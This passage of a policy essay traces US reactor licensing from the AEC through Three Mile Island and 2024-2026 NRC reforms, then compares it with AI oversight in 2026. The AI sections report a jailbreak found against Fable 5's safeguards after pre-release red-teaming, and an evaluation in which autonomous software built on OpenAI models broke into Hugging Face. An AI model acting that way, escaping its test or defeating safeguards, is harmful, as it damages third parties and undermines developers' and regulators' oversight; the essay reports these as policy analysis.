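The new plants were also far larger. Oyster Creek was to produce 515 electric megawatts, when no operating reactor produced much more than 200. Before Oyster Creek started up in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 even larger reactors, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. Manufacturers called this way of scaling up "design by extrapolation". They had done the same with coal plants since the early 1950s, and by the late 1960s utilities were finding that the biggest coal plants did not run as well as the older ones.

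Case-by-case review slowed as the workload grew. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about half while its licensing and inspection work grew about sevenfold. A construction permit took about a year in 1965 and more than 18 months by 1970. One utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition. Some of the delay came from a shortage of qualified people, which written rules could not fix, and some from safety questions about the larger reactors.

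### When the containment might not hold

The most serious of these questions cast doubt on the calculation behind Part 100. Manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion to the reactors, so a melted core might now break through one. The molten fuel might burn through the concrete floor, which engineers called the "China syndrome" because the fuel would be heading down into the earth, as if toward China. It might also set off a steam explosion or release gases that could explode.

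After a warning from the Safeguards Committee, the AEC appointed a task force in 1966 under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge and a former member of the committee. In October 1967, the task force reported that a core meltdown was improbable and that it had confidence in the emergency cooling designs, but it acknowledged that the containment could fail if the cooling did. Walker calls this a milestone because protecting the public from a large plant now meant preventing a meltdown.

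In an emergency, tanks and pumps were meant to flood the core with water, or spray it from above, before the decay heat could melt the fuel. Nobody had tried this in a large reactor that had just lost its coolant. Since the early 1960s, the AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho, the Loss-of-Fluid-Tests facility, to find out what would happen. The project suffered from weak management and a change of design. The AEC also diverted money from it to breeder reactors, over the objections of its own regulatory staff and the Safeguards Committee.

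### The General Design Criteria

By the mid-1960s the condition Price had set for writing standards was closer to being met. Almost every new order was for one of two types of water-cooled reactor, and reviewers were asking the same questions about each. In November 1965 the AEC issued 27 draft criteria for the design of power plants. A version with 70 criteria followed in July 1967, and applicants began comparing their designs with it. In February 1971 the AEC adopted a final set of 55 as Appendix A to Part 50, its main reactor regulation. They covered the whole plant, from the control rods and electrical supply to the valves on pipes that pass through the containment wall.

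Criterion 35, which dealt with the problem that Ergen's task force had studied, required "a system to provide abundant emergency core cooling". After any loss of coolant, the system had to remove heat fast enough to prevent damage that would stop water from reaching the fuel, and to keep the reaction between hot metal and water negligible. It had to do this even if any single component failed, whether power came only from the grid or only from the plant's own generators.

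The criterion required "abundant" cooling but left the method to the designer. It gave no flow rate or pump size, so it could apply to both types of reactor and to later designs. This answered the old objection that rules would freeze the technology. But reviewers still had to rely on calculations to decide how much cooling was "abundant".

The single-failure requirement was more definite, but narrower than it looks. Two identical pumps would satisfy it, even though a common-cause failure could disable both. The 1967 draft had gone further, calling for at least two emergency cooling systems, each sufficient alone and preferably working on different principles. The final version allowed a single system with enough redundant components.

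While the AEC was adopting the criteria, its contractors in Idaho were running small tests for the delayed reactor project. They electrically heated a nine-inch model core, let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept about 90 percent of the coolant from reaching the core, and it flowed out through the same break. The tests showed that engineers' methods for predicting coolant flow could be badly wrong, but did not prove that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a power reactor in size and in the layout of its coolant channels.

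In June 1971 the AEC responded with interim criteria for emergency cooling, this time with a numerical limit. After a loss of coolant, the metal of the fuel rods must not get hotter than 2,300°F. Some plants would have to run at lower power to comply. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the interim criteria "operationally vague and meaningless", and some scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts, which the AEC tried to settle at public hearings in 1972 and 1973. The limit applied to a calculated temperature, because no one had measured a real one in a full-size core, and the calculations used the same kind of methods that the Idaho tests had called into question.

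## What did review in advance achieve, and what did it miss?

When the AEC opened hearings on emergency cooling in January 1972, engineers disagreed about whether the cooling would work. Critics also doubted that the agency, which was responsible for promoting reactors, would admit it if the cooling didn't work. Later events provided some evidence on both points. They also led to the opposite complaint, that safety review had made reactors too expensive to build.

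### One agency with two jobs

In 1954 Congress wanted nuclear power quickly, and the AEC employed or paid most of the country's reactor experts. A separate regulator would have had to hire them away. According to Walker, officials also thought promotion and safety were compatible, because a bad accident could destroy the new industry.

That is a good reason for a promoter to care about safety, but it is weaker for very rare accidents, because an official who approves a doubtful plant will probably see it open on time and retire before anything goes wrong. Much also depended on discretion. Rogers McCullough, the Safeguards Committee's chairman, told the Joint Committee in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment". Outsiders had to trust the people making that judgment, but by 1972 the AEC had given them reasons to distrust it. It had tried to keep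 its advisers' doubts about the PRDC reactor confidential, withheld Brookhaven's revised accident study, and taken money from safety tests to pay for breeder reactors.

The cooling hearings lasted until the summer of 1973 and took up about 125 days. The physicist Henry Kendall and the economist Daniel Ford, both from the Union of Concerned Scientists, prepared the case for a coalition of local groups. Their best evidence came from the AEC's own experts. Two members of its regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had advised in June 1971 that nobody could predict the systems' performance well enough to base licenses on it. Philip Rittenhouse of the Oak Ridge laboratory testified that he also had doubts, and named more than two dozen colleagues who shared them.

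In December 1973 the AEC adopted final criteria that lowered the maximum calculated temperature for the metal of the fuel rods from 2,300°F to 2,200°F and limited how much of the metal could react with steam. Consolidated Edison shut down its first Indian Point reactor the next year because the emergency cooling did not meet the AEC's requirements.

The delayed test reactor in Idaho first simulated a large pipe break with a working nuclear core in December 1978. The fuel stayed much cooler than the AEC's calculation method predicted. The cooling systems were therefore probably better than the critics had feared, but the AEC had licensed dozens of plants before anyone could show this.

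By then the AEC no longer existed. According to the NRC, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed by 1974 that different agencies should promote and regulate it. The White House also wanted a single agency for energy research because of the 1973 oil embargo. Congress gave the AEC's research and weapons work to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, later part of the Department of Energy, and its regulatory work to the NRC. The NRC started with the AEC's regulatory staff and rules, and its first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner.

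### Three Mile Island

Both agencies had reviewed the reactor that melted at Three Mile Island. The AEC issued its construction permit in 1969, and the NRC issued its operating license in February 1978, thirteen months before the accident.

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down, pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened. The control rods dropped within seconds and ended the chain reaction. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it was shut.

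Opponents at the 1972 hearings had doubted that emergency cooling would work. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps started automatically, as designed, about two minutes into the accident, but the operators cut back the flow because a gauge suggested that the system held too much water. Water was actually escaping through the open valve, near where the gauge measured the level. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve, and by then the top of the core was uncovered.

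About 15 curies of iodine 131 escaped, compared with about 20,000 at Windscale. Federal agencies estimated that the 2 million people living nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, less than from a chest X-ray, and that nobody off the site received more than about 100 millirem. The AEC's site criteria had used a reference dose of 25,000 millirem. On the agencies' estimates, the radiation would cause less than one extra death from cancer. The epidemiologist Steven Wing and colleagues argued in 1997 that the pattern of cancers downwind pointed to larger doses, but the Columbia University team that had collected the data found no convincing evidence of this.

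The low doses are the best evidence for review in advance. Reviewers had insisted for two decades on a strong containment, and this one held when hydrogen burned inside it that afternoon. But pumps moved radioactive water into a neighboring building, and gas escaped from there, much as it had through the pipes at Waltz Mill in 1960. There was also some luck. Engineers found years later that about 20 tons of molten fuel had flowed to the bottom of the steel reactor vessel, which held even though nobody had designed it to.

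President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), concluded that the main effect on health had been mental distress. It found that the operators had turned a minor failure into a serious accident, but put much of the blame on their training, their written procedures and a confusing control room in which more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident.

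The commission also criticized the reviewers for concentrating on large pipe breaks. The reviewers had assumed that a plant able to survive a large break could survive a small one. But a small leak can go on for hours, during which people can misunderstand what is happening, whereas a large break requires the equipment to act almost immediately. Small leaks are also more common, yet the NRC had done little about them since the Reactor Safety Study warned of them in 1975.

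In September 1977, 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock and Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, urged the company to warn its customers, but it had not sent them new instructions by the time of the accident. No review before operation could have contained this lesson. Somebody had to learn it from one plant and tell the others, and neither the company nor the NRC did so in time.

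The Kemeny Commission thought some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived at the NRC, so splitting the agency had not been enough. After the accident, the NRC paid much more attention to operator training, small equipment failures, emergency planning and the operating histories of plants.

### Could a clean record show that licensing worked?

The safety record of licensed American plants before 1979 was too short to show that major accidents would be rare. Supporters of nuclear power could truthfully say that no plant had caused a public disaster, but by the end of 1974 the country's power reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 250 years. When an event has not happened in a given number of years, statisticians can usually rule out only rates above about three divided by that number. Here the limit is 3 in 250, or about 1 in 83 for each reactor per year. With 100 reactors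 running, a true rate that high would mean more than one major accident a year.

The Three Mile Island accident happened after roughly 500 reactor-years of US operation. The total is now about 5,000, and Three Mile Island is still the only accident that melted a large part of a full-size commercial reactor's core. One such accident in 5,000 reactor-years is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one per 900 reactor-years to one per 200,000. Most of the 5,000 reactor-years came after the NRC had changed its rules in response to the accident, so the record is not entirely due to the AEC's original system.

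There was also no comparison group, because every commercial reactor in the country had a license. The government's unlicensed reactors had a worse record, but many of them were experiments. The containment at Three Mile Island is more convincing evidence, because investigators could trace what it held back. In 1986 a Soviet reactor at Chernobyl, which had no comparable containment, released tens of millions of curies of iodine 131. That comparison probably makes the American system look better than it was, since the explosion at Chernobyl might have broken an American containment.

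### How much of the cost came from regulation?

In 1954 AEC chairman Lewis Strauss said that nuclear electricity might become "too cheap to meter". Walker calls this a far-fetched long-term hope, and in the 1970s costs rose rapidly. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), the energy analyst Charles Komanoff studied 46 American reactors completed between 1971 and 1978 and found that the cost per kilowatt of capacity had risen 142 percent after inflation. He attributed most of the increase to stricter safety standards. He also saw a reason for those standards, since with more reactors running, each had to be safer to keep the total risk from growing.

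*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes less of the rise in costs to regulation. It breaks down the cost of a plant item by item. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of that increase.

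The two studies cover different years, and their methods also bias the results in different directions. Komanoff used the growth of the nuclear industry as a proxy for stricter regulation, so his result may include other things that grew at the same time, such as a shortage of skilled workers. He probably attributed too much of the cost increase to regulation. The later study could separate these factors better, but a simple reading of it attributes too little to regulation, because regulation affects how much supervision a project needs. If a new rule forces a contractor to rebuild a wall, the extra engineers and supervisors count as soft costs.

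Some of the expense came from reviewing too little in advance. The AEC issued permits for unfinished designs, and builders then had to alter half-built plants as the rules changed. The NRC later offered a single license for both construction and operation, based on a more complete design. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had this kind of license but still cost more than twice the original estimate.

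Strict review could also harm the public by keeping utilities on coal, which kills people through air pollution every year without any accident. The AEC's reviewers had no duty to weigh those deaths against the risk from a reactor. This is a serious objection, but how much it matters depends on how many plants utilities would have built under looser rules. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and important reasons included high interest rates and slower growth in demand for electricity.

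### Rewriting the rules, 2024 to 2026

Congress and the president have recently taken the side of those who think the NRC is too strict. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 requires the agency to license reactors efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. President Donald Trump went further on May 23, 2025, with Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). He complained that 133 of the reactors authorized between 1954 and 1978 were completed, while only two authorized since then had entered commercial operation. The cancelled orders of the 1970s account for much of that difference.

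Trump ordered the NRC to make "facilitating nuclear power" part of its mission, along with safety, and to revise all its regulations within 18 months. The order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on an application to build and run a new reactor, and a year to decide on an application to keep an existing one running. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that the ADVANCE Act had set a deadline of 25 months. In 1970 the AEC was taking more than 18 months to review a construction permit alone. To enforce the new deadlines, the order called for caps on the hourly fees that applicants pay for review, and the NRC adopted fixed caps in June 2026.

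Companies had asked for faster decisions. Joe Dominguez, head of Constellation, the country's largest nuclear operator, attended the signing. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* quotes his complaint that "we're answering silly questions, not the important ones".

The NRC has since finished several rules:

- In March 2026 it approved Part 53, an optional route to a license. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that it makes calculations of accident probability central to deciding which equipment matters for safety. Such calculations mostly played a supporting part under the older rules.
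- In October it let applicants reuse test data from reactors that the Departments of Energy and Defense have sponsored.
- In November it published a rule on contested hearings, which applies to cases announced from December 3. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026), a hearing must finish within 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on the complexity of the case.

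Under the hearings rule, a case starts soon after the NRC accepts an opponent's objection, without waiting for the staff to finish its technical review. Matt Pociask, the NRC's general counsel, said that hearings would end no later than that review. Opponents may therefore have to argue their case before the staff's analysis is complete, a milder form of the problem that outsiders had in 1956. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC dropped two of its stricter proposals, which would have limited representation by non-lawyers and made opponents argue the merits of an objection before it was admitted.

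The data rule revives an older worry, because the NRC will now rely more on evidence from the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's work of developing reactors. Common Dreams' *Coalition Rips Trump Plan to 'Rubber-Stamp' Nuclear Reactors as Dangerous and Illegal* reports that antinuclear groups called the proposal unlawful and recalled why Congress had abolished the AEC. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* lists the Heritage Foundation and two reactor companies among the proposal's supporters. The NRC replied that it would still review each plant independently, and added a passage to the final rule confirming that safety standards had not changed.

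Trump also ordered the NRC to cut the Safeguards Committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum, and to confine its licensing reviews to issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". On November 17, 2026, the NRC published a rule to do this. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) says the rule will take effect on February 1, 2027, unless the agency receives significant objections by December 17. The committee, which recently had nine members, must keep at least seven. It will no longer automatically review license renewals or report on the NRC's safety research. It also loses its right to propose a new rule and get an answer within 90 days, though the Kemeny Commission had wanted to strengthen its power to start new rules. The NRC estimates savings of less than $400,000 a year, so the main argument for the change is speed. Greg Halnon, the committee's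 chairman, supported the change.

The largest package, which the NRC proposed on July 1, 2026, is still unfinished. It contains 17 sets of changes to how the agency approves sites, designs, construction and operation. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One* quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh promising to remove "unnecessary conservatism". He hoped to have a final version for the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, after the president's deadline of November 23.

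A separate proposal on radiation drew criticism from both sides. The NRC would drop its requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" but keep assuming that even small doses carry some risk. Reason's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Ignores Trump's Order To Revise Radiation Exposure Limits* (2026) objects that the change would save the industry only $9.53 million a year. A letter to Nieh published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) raised the opposite concern, that some plants could ask for higher limits on doses to the public. It also asked whether anyone had studied the combined effect on safety of changing 27 rules at once.

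The NRC's independence is in question too. A White House office now reviews its rules before they are published. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which tracks these rules, found that a minor one on credit ratings had been under review for 358 days. Acharya (2026), in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, reports that Nieh defended the agency's autonomy and said that rising demand for power requires faster decisions. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the NRC was losing its most experienced people.

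Inspection may matter more than any of the licensing changes, because the failures at Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse appeared only after the plants were running. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, describes an internal NRC proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40 percent. The proposal would keep the inspectors based permanently at each plant and cut the hours of visiting specialists, who check things such as maintenance, radiation protection and emergency plans. One NRC employee said, "We have found stuff the plants did not find."

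## Is AI on the same path?

As of December 2026, no American law requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases an AI model. Even so, the federal government has taken one model off the market for nearly three weeks and persuaded another company to delay a public launch, without publishing the standard it applied. Officials therefore have some of the power that the Atomic Energy Commission had over new products, although most of the conditions that led Congress to require licenses for reactors in 1954 are absent for AI.

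### Private companies came first

In 1954 companies could not own power reactors, so they wanted Congress to change the law and had good reason to accept a license in return. AI developers needed no such change. They built the leading models with private money and were selling access to them before any government had tested one, so a licensing law would restrict a business that is already legal.

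One executive order shows how much resistance a plan to review AI models before release can meet. In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration was considering a federal review of the most capable models. An early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Some officials compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. By late May the draft made the review voluntary and gave the government 90 days of access to each model. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House had invited executives to the signing but cancelled it after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks.

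Trump signed a weaker version on June 2. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* asks developers to offer the government access to a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. It also bars anyone from using it to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Eisenhower also wanted minimum regulation in 1954, but his bill required a license.

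On this point, AI looks more like the X-ray machine than the reactor. The AEC's staff left X-ray generators out of the licensing rules, partly because trained people were already running them and partly because the United States had no monopoly on the know-how. Both reasons apply to AI, since its developers are established and companies in other countries, notably China, also build capable models.

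### Who has the knowledge?

Until reactor licensing began, the AEC owned every reactor in the country's atomic program. Companies learned the technology from its laboratories, and the law made most of it secret. With AI, the companies have the knowledge, and the government has to ask them for it.

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the official notice of the newer agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, says they provide for evaluations before release. Britain has a similar body,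 the AI Security Institute, which also depends on developers' cooperation.

These institutes do some of what the AEC's hazards staff did. They meet developers early and look for failures the designers have missed. But they have never built a frontier model, and they have less theory to work with. A reactor reviewer could calculate the steam pressure from a broken pipe and check whether the containment would hold it, while someone testing an AI model mostly has to try things and see what the model does.

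Anthropic's Fable 5 shows the limits of such testing. Its safeguards are meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks, among other things. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the American government, the British institute, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before launch. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which is a method that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Soon after the launch, outside researchers found a narrower one. Teller's committee had the same difficulty, because it could review only accidents that somebody had thought of.

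The government now has its own secrets about AI. Under the June order, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet that definition.

Officials finished the details of the voluntary framework by the start of August but did not publish them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but outsiders cannot check whether the testers agreed.

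Secrecy is easier to justify for the tests used to assess AI models than for the rules on which models need review. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. She points out that the government has long published the thresholds in its export-control rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. Officials could do the same for AI by announcing which capabilities trigger a review. Even the AEC, which had no numerical standard for accidents and hid its experts' advice on the PRDC reactor, published its licensing regulation and let the public see applications.

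The AEC's conflict between promoting a technology and keeping it safe also exists in AI policy. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, using his administration's now-preferred name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the group's job as coordinating federal efforts to keep the country in the lead, and the group is also to report on AI's risks.

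Congress has no equivalent for AI of the Joint Committee, whose chairman forced the AEC to show him the PRDC letter. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. On December 1, Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as their leader. His challenger, Chris Van Hollen, had supported a joint committee on AI.

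### Fuel, chips and weights

Until 1964 the government owned the fuel in every private reactor and could take it back. A government might have similar control over AI through the specialized chips that train and run models and through the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

The US government already decides which foreign buyers may have advanced chips. Licensing records released in November by a House committee chairman showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. That month the department also moved against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. These rules give officials no authority over what an American developer trains on chips it has bought. Unlike reactors, which need new fuel, chips also work for years without fresh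 supplies.

Model weights are even harder to control. An inspector could weigh uranium and find that some was missing, but a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place. Harold Price thought reactor owners would guard their fuel because they had to pay for any they lost. A developer still has its weights after a theft, although they may lose much of their commercial value. Once a developer publishes its weights, nobody can recall all the copies.

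In June 2026 the government showed that it could nevertheless shut off a finished model. On June 12 Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the more powerful cybersecurity model on which Fable 5 is built. Anthropic said it could comply only by turning both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

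The directive gave no details of the danger. The company understood it to concern a jailbreak and argued that the flaws exposed in a demonstration were minor and that other public models could find them too. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says the researchers who found the jailbreak reportedly worked at Amazon. Anonymous sources also mentioned a fear, which nobody has confirmed, that a Chinese-linked group might use it.

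The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for present and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks its promises or circumstances change.

In practice, this was much like the AEC's power to take back fuel. It was quick, and it worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. It would do little about a model whose weights were already public. It also came with less explanation than the AEC gave in 1960 when it told Westinghouse not to restart its damaged test reactor. The AEC had sent investigators, and it published their report.

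### An estimate that nobody has published

When Congress debated reactor liability in 1957, it had WASH-740, an estimate of the deaths and damage that a reactor accident might cause. The federal government has published no comparable estimate for frontier AI models. On June 30, John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, but a legislator cannot use that comparison to set an insurance requirement.

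Some of the people who build AI models think the worst case is human extinction. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The nearest parallel in WASH-740 is the experts' "feeling" about the odds of a major radioactive release. Those experts were sincere too, but they had no accidents to count, and their guesses differed by a factor of 10,000.

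Brookhaven's estimate of the damage had a firmer basis because its team knew roughly how much radioactive material a core contained and could calculate how the wind would carry it. An AI model has no such stock of material to limit the harm, which depends on what people and other software do with the model. Analysts might still estimate the harm in particular cases, such as a cyberattack on a regional power grid. The Super Intelligence Force is due to report within 120 days of its creation, by about early February 2027.

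Legislators have meanwhile chosen thresholds without an estimate. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would let the government block a model threatening more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft borrows language from California's AI laws. Congress similarly picked a workable round number, $500 million, for its reactor indemnity.

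### What the companies want from Congress

Reactor owners wanted a liability law so badly that Senator Anderson was able to add requirements for public hearings and published safety reports to it. AI developers went into business without a liability cap, so Congress cannot demand a safety review in exchange for one. Some legislators want to increase developers' liability instead. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

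But companies do want protection from a different set of rules in every state, which only Congress can provide. Anthropic's own draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This is the closest thing in AI policy to the bargain of 1957.

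As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from adding obligations on audits, incident reports and disclosure of risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, now wants to keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one. The industry would then gain less from the bill and have less reason to accept new federal powers, but without her change the public would lose state protection and depend on how good the federal rules are.

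### A plant stays where it is

The AEC approved each reactor for a particular site. An AI developer may release several models a year, change them afterward, and offer them to millions of people who connect them to other software. A review of the model alone could miss a danger that appears only when someone gives the model access to a bank account or a laboratory.

General Electric complained in 1960 that asking permission for every change to its Vallecitos reactor would slow its research. An AI developer could make a much stronger case for the same complaint. The AEC's compromise, which let the company make changes within set limits if they raised no new safety question, might suit software better than the original rule would. Regulators would still have to define what counts as a new safety question for a system whose abilities its makers cannot fully predict.

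Software is easier to withdraw than a reactor. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on the day it received the directive, while Fermi 1 was out of service for four years after its fuel melted. But every copy of a model has the same faults, so a flaw in a widely used model is a common-cause failure on a far larger scale than two disabled pumps.

The AEC's two-step license fits AI badly. A half-built reactor contains no fuel, but an AI model can do harm while its developer is still testing it.

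### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that autonomous software built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Broadband Breakfast reports that the breach began during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, and that it involved an unreleased model.

OpenAI's test resembles an early test-reactor accident. Its engineers provoked dangerous behavior on purpose, as Argonne's did with BORAX-I in 1954, and the behavior went further than they expected. But Argonne had chosen a remote site, and most of the debris stayed there, while OpenAI's test led to a breach at another company. In that respect, the intrusion is closer to the Westinghouse accident of 1960, when radioactive gas escaped from a private test reactor.

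Whether it ends the claim that no serious accident has happened depends on what "serious" means. For reactors, the useful distinction was between accidents at experimental machines and a major accident at a licensed commercial plant. AI has not had a major accident by a similar standard. Baker Botts reviewed the incidents that leading laboratories have disclosed and found no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. But nobody can now claim that a developer's tests endanger only the developer. Congress also knows more about how AI fails than it knew about how reactors fail in August 1954, before the accidents at Windscale and SL-1.

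Legislators may not have learned the right lesson from the breach. Two days after OpenAI disclosed it, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would make developers report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order that a system be slowed or stopped. On its face, the bill would not have applied to the OpenAI breach, because it covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems that a company offers to others.

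There is a case for some exemption because testers have to provoke dangerous behavior to measure it, and reporting every instance would overwhelm officials with paperwork. That does not justify exempting tests in which the AI escapes into someone else's computers. The 1954 Act had a comparable gap, because the AEC's own experiments, such as the Sodium Reactor Experiment, needed no license.

### Who can stop a release?

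The main arrangements in December 2026 give outsiders very different amounts of power:

| Arrangement | What it asks of developers | Can an outsider stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by CAISI and the June order's framework | Voluntary access before release | Not by law, though officials can ask for a delay |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Voluntary access | No |
| American export controls | A license, if the Commerce Department demands one | Yes, in effect, if the developer cannot exclude foreign users |
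| European Union's AI Act | Risk assessment, documents and incident reports | Not by withholding approval, but regulators can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's law, and New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | Published safety plans and incident reports | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |

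The European Union has the strongest permanent powers. Its rules for the most capable general-purpose models apply by default to any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can test a model itself, fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the developer to restrict or recall the model in the EU. Unlike an AEC applicant, who had to satisfy reviewers first, a developer can release a model without approval, so the Commission has to find a problem and act on it.

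The American state laws depend on disclosure. In *United States*, Tam contrasts their binding duties with the federal government's preference for voluntary safeguards. A published safety plan lets outsiders check a company's conduct against it, which people near a reactor could not do in 1956. The Illinois audits go further, but once a year is infrequent when companies release new models every few months.

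The White House accord has the least legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document with Trump on September 29. It calls for four layers of checks: internal controls, a company team to see that they work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord creates no penalties, names no supervising agency, and does not specify what the auditors must test. Each company also picks its own auditor. The AEC chose the Safeguards Committee's members, which was a weakness, but reactor owners did not choose them, and the committee's reports were public after 1957.

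Federal officials have more influence than their formal powers alone give them. In June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Altman posted, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." De Mooy suspects that developers go along with such requests because resisting would be worse for them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result "de facto" licensing.

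That description fits the effect on companies, but they get few of the benefits of a license. A reactor owner could read the regulation, get a written decision and appeal to a court. Anthropic had government testers examine Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and another part of the government shut the model down anyway. The June order gives officials a role in choosing a model's first users, and Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that this could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already suing over the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply chain risk. This uncertainty gives developers a reason to want a written law. Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress in 1954 that clear rules mattered most.

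Developers also hold models back voluntarily. Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos only to selected partners after the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers.

A developer loses sales when it holds back a model, and even the AEC rarely refused a power reactor outright. The decision to hold back Mythos shows that developers can act on worrying test results. But a company that holds back a model also chose the tests, and it can reverse that decision without explaining why. A competitor with the same results might release its model. Outsiders cannot count the decisions that are never made public.

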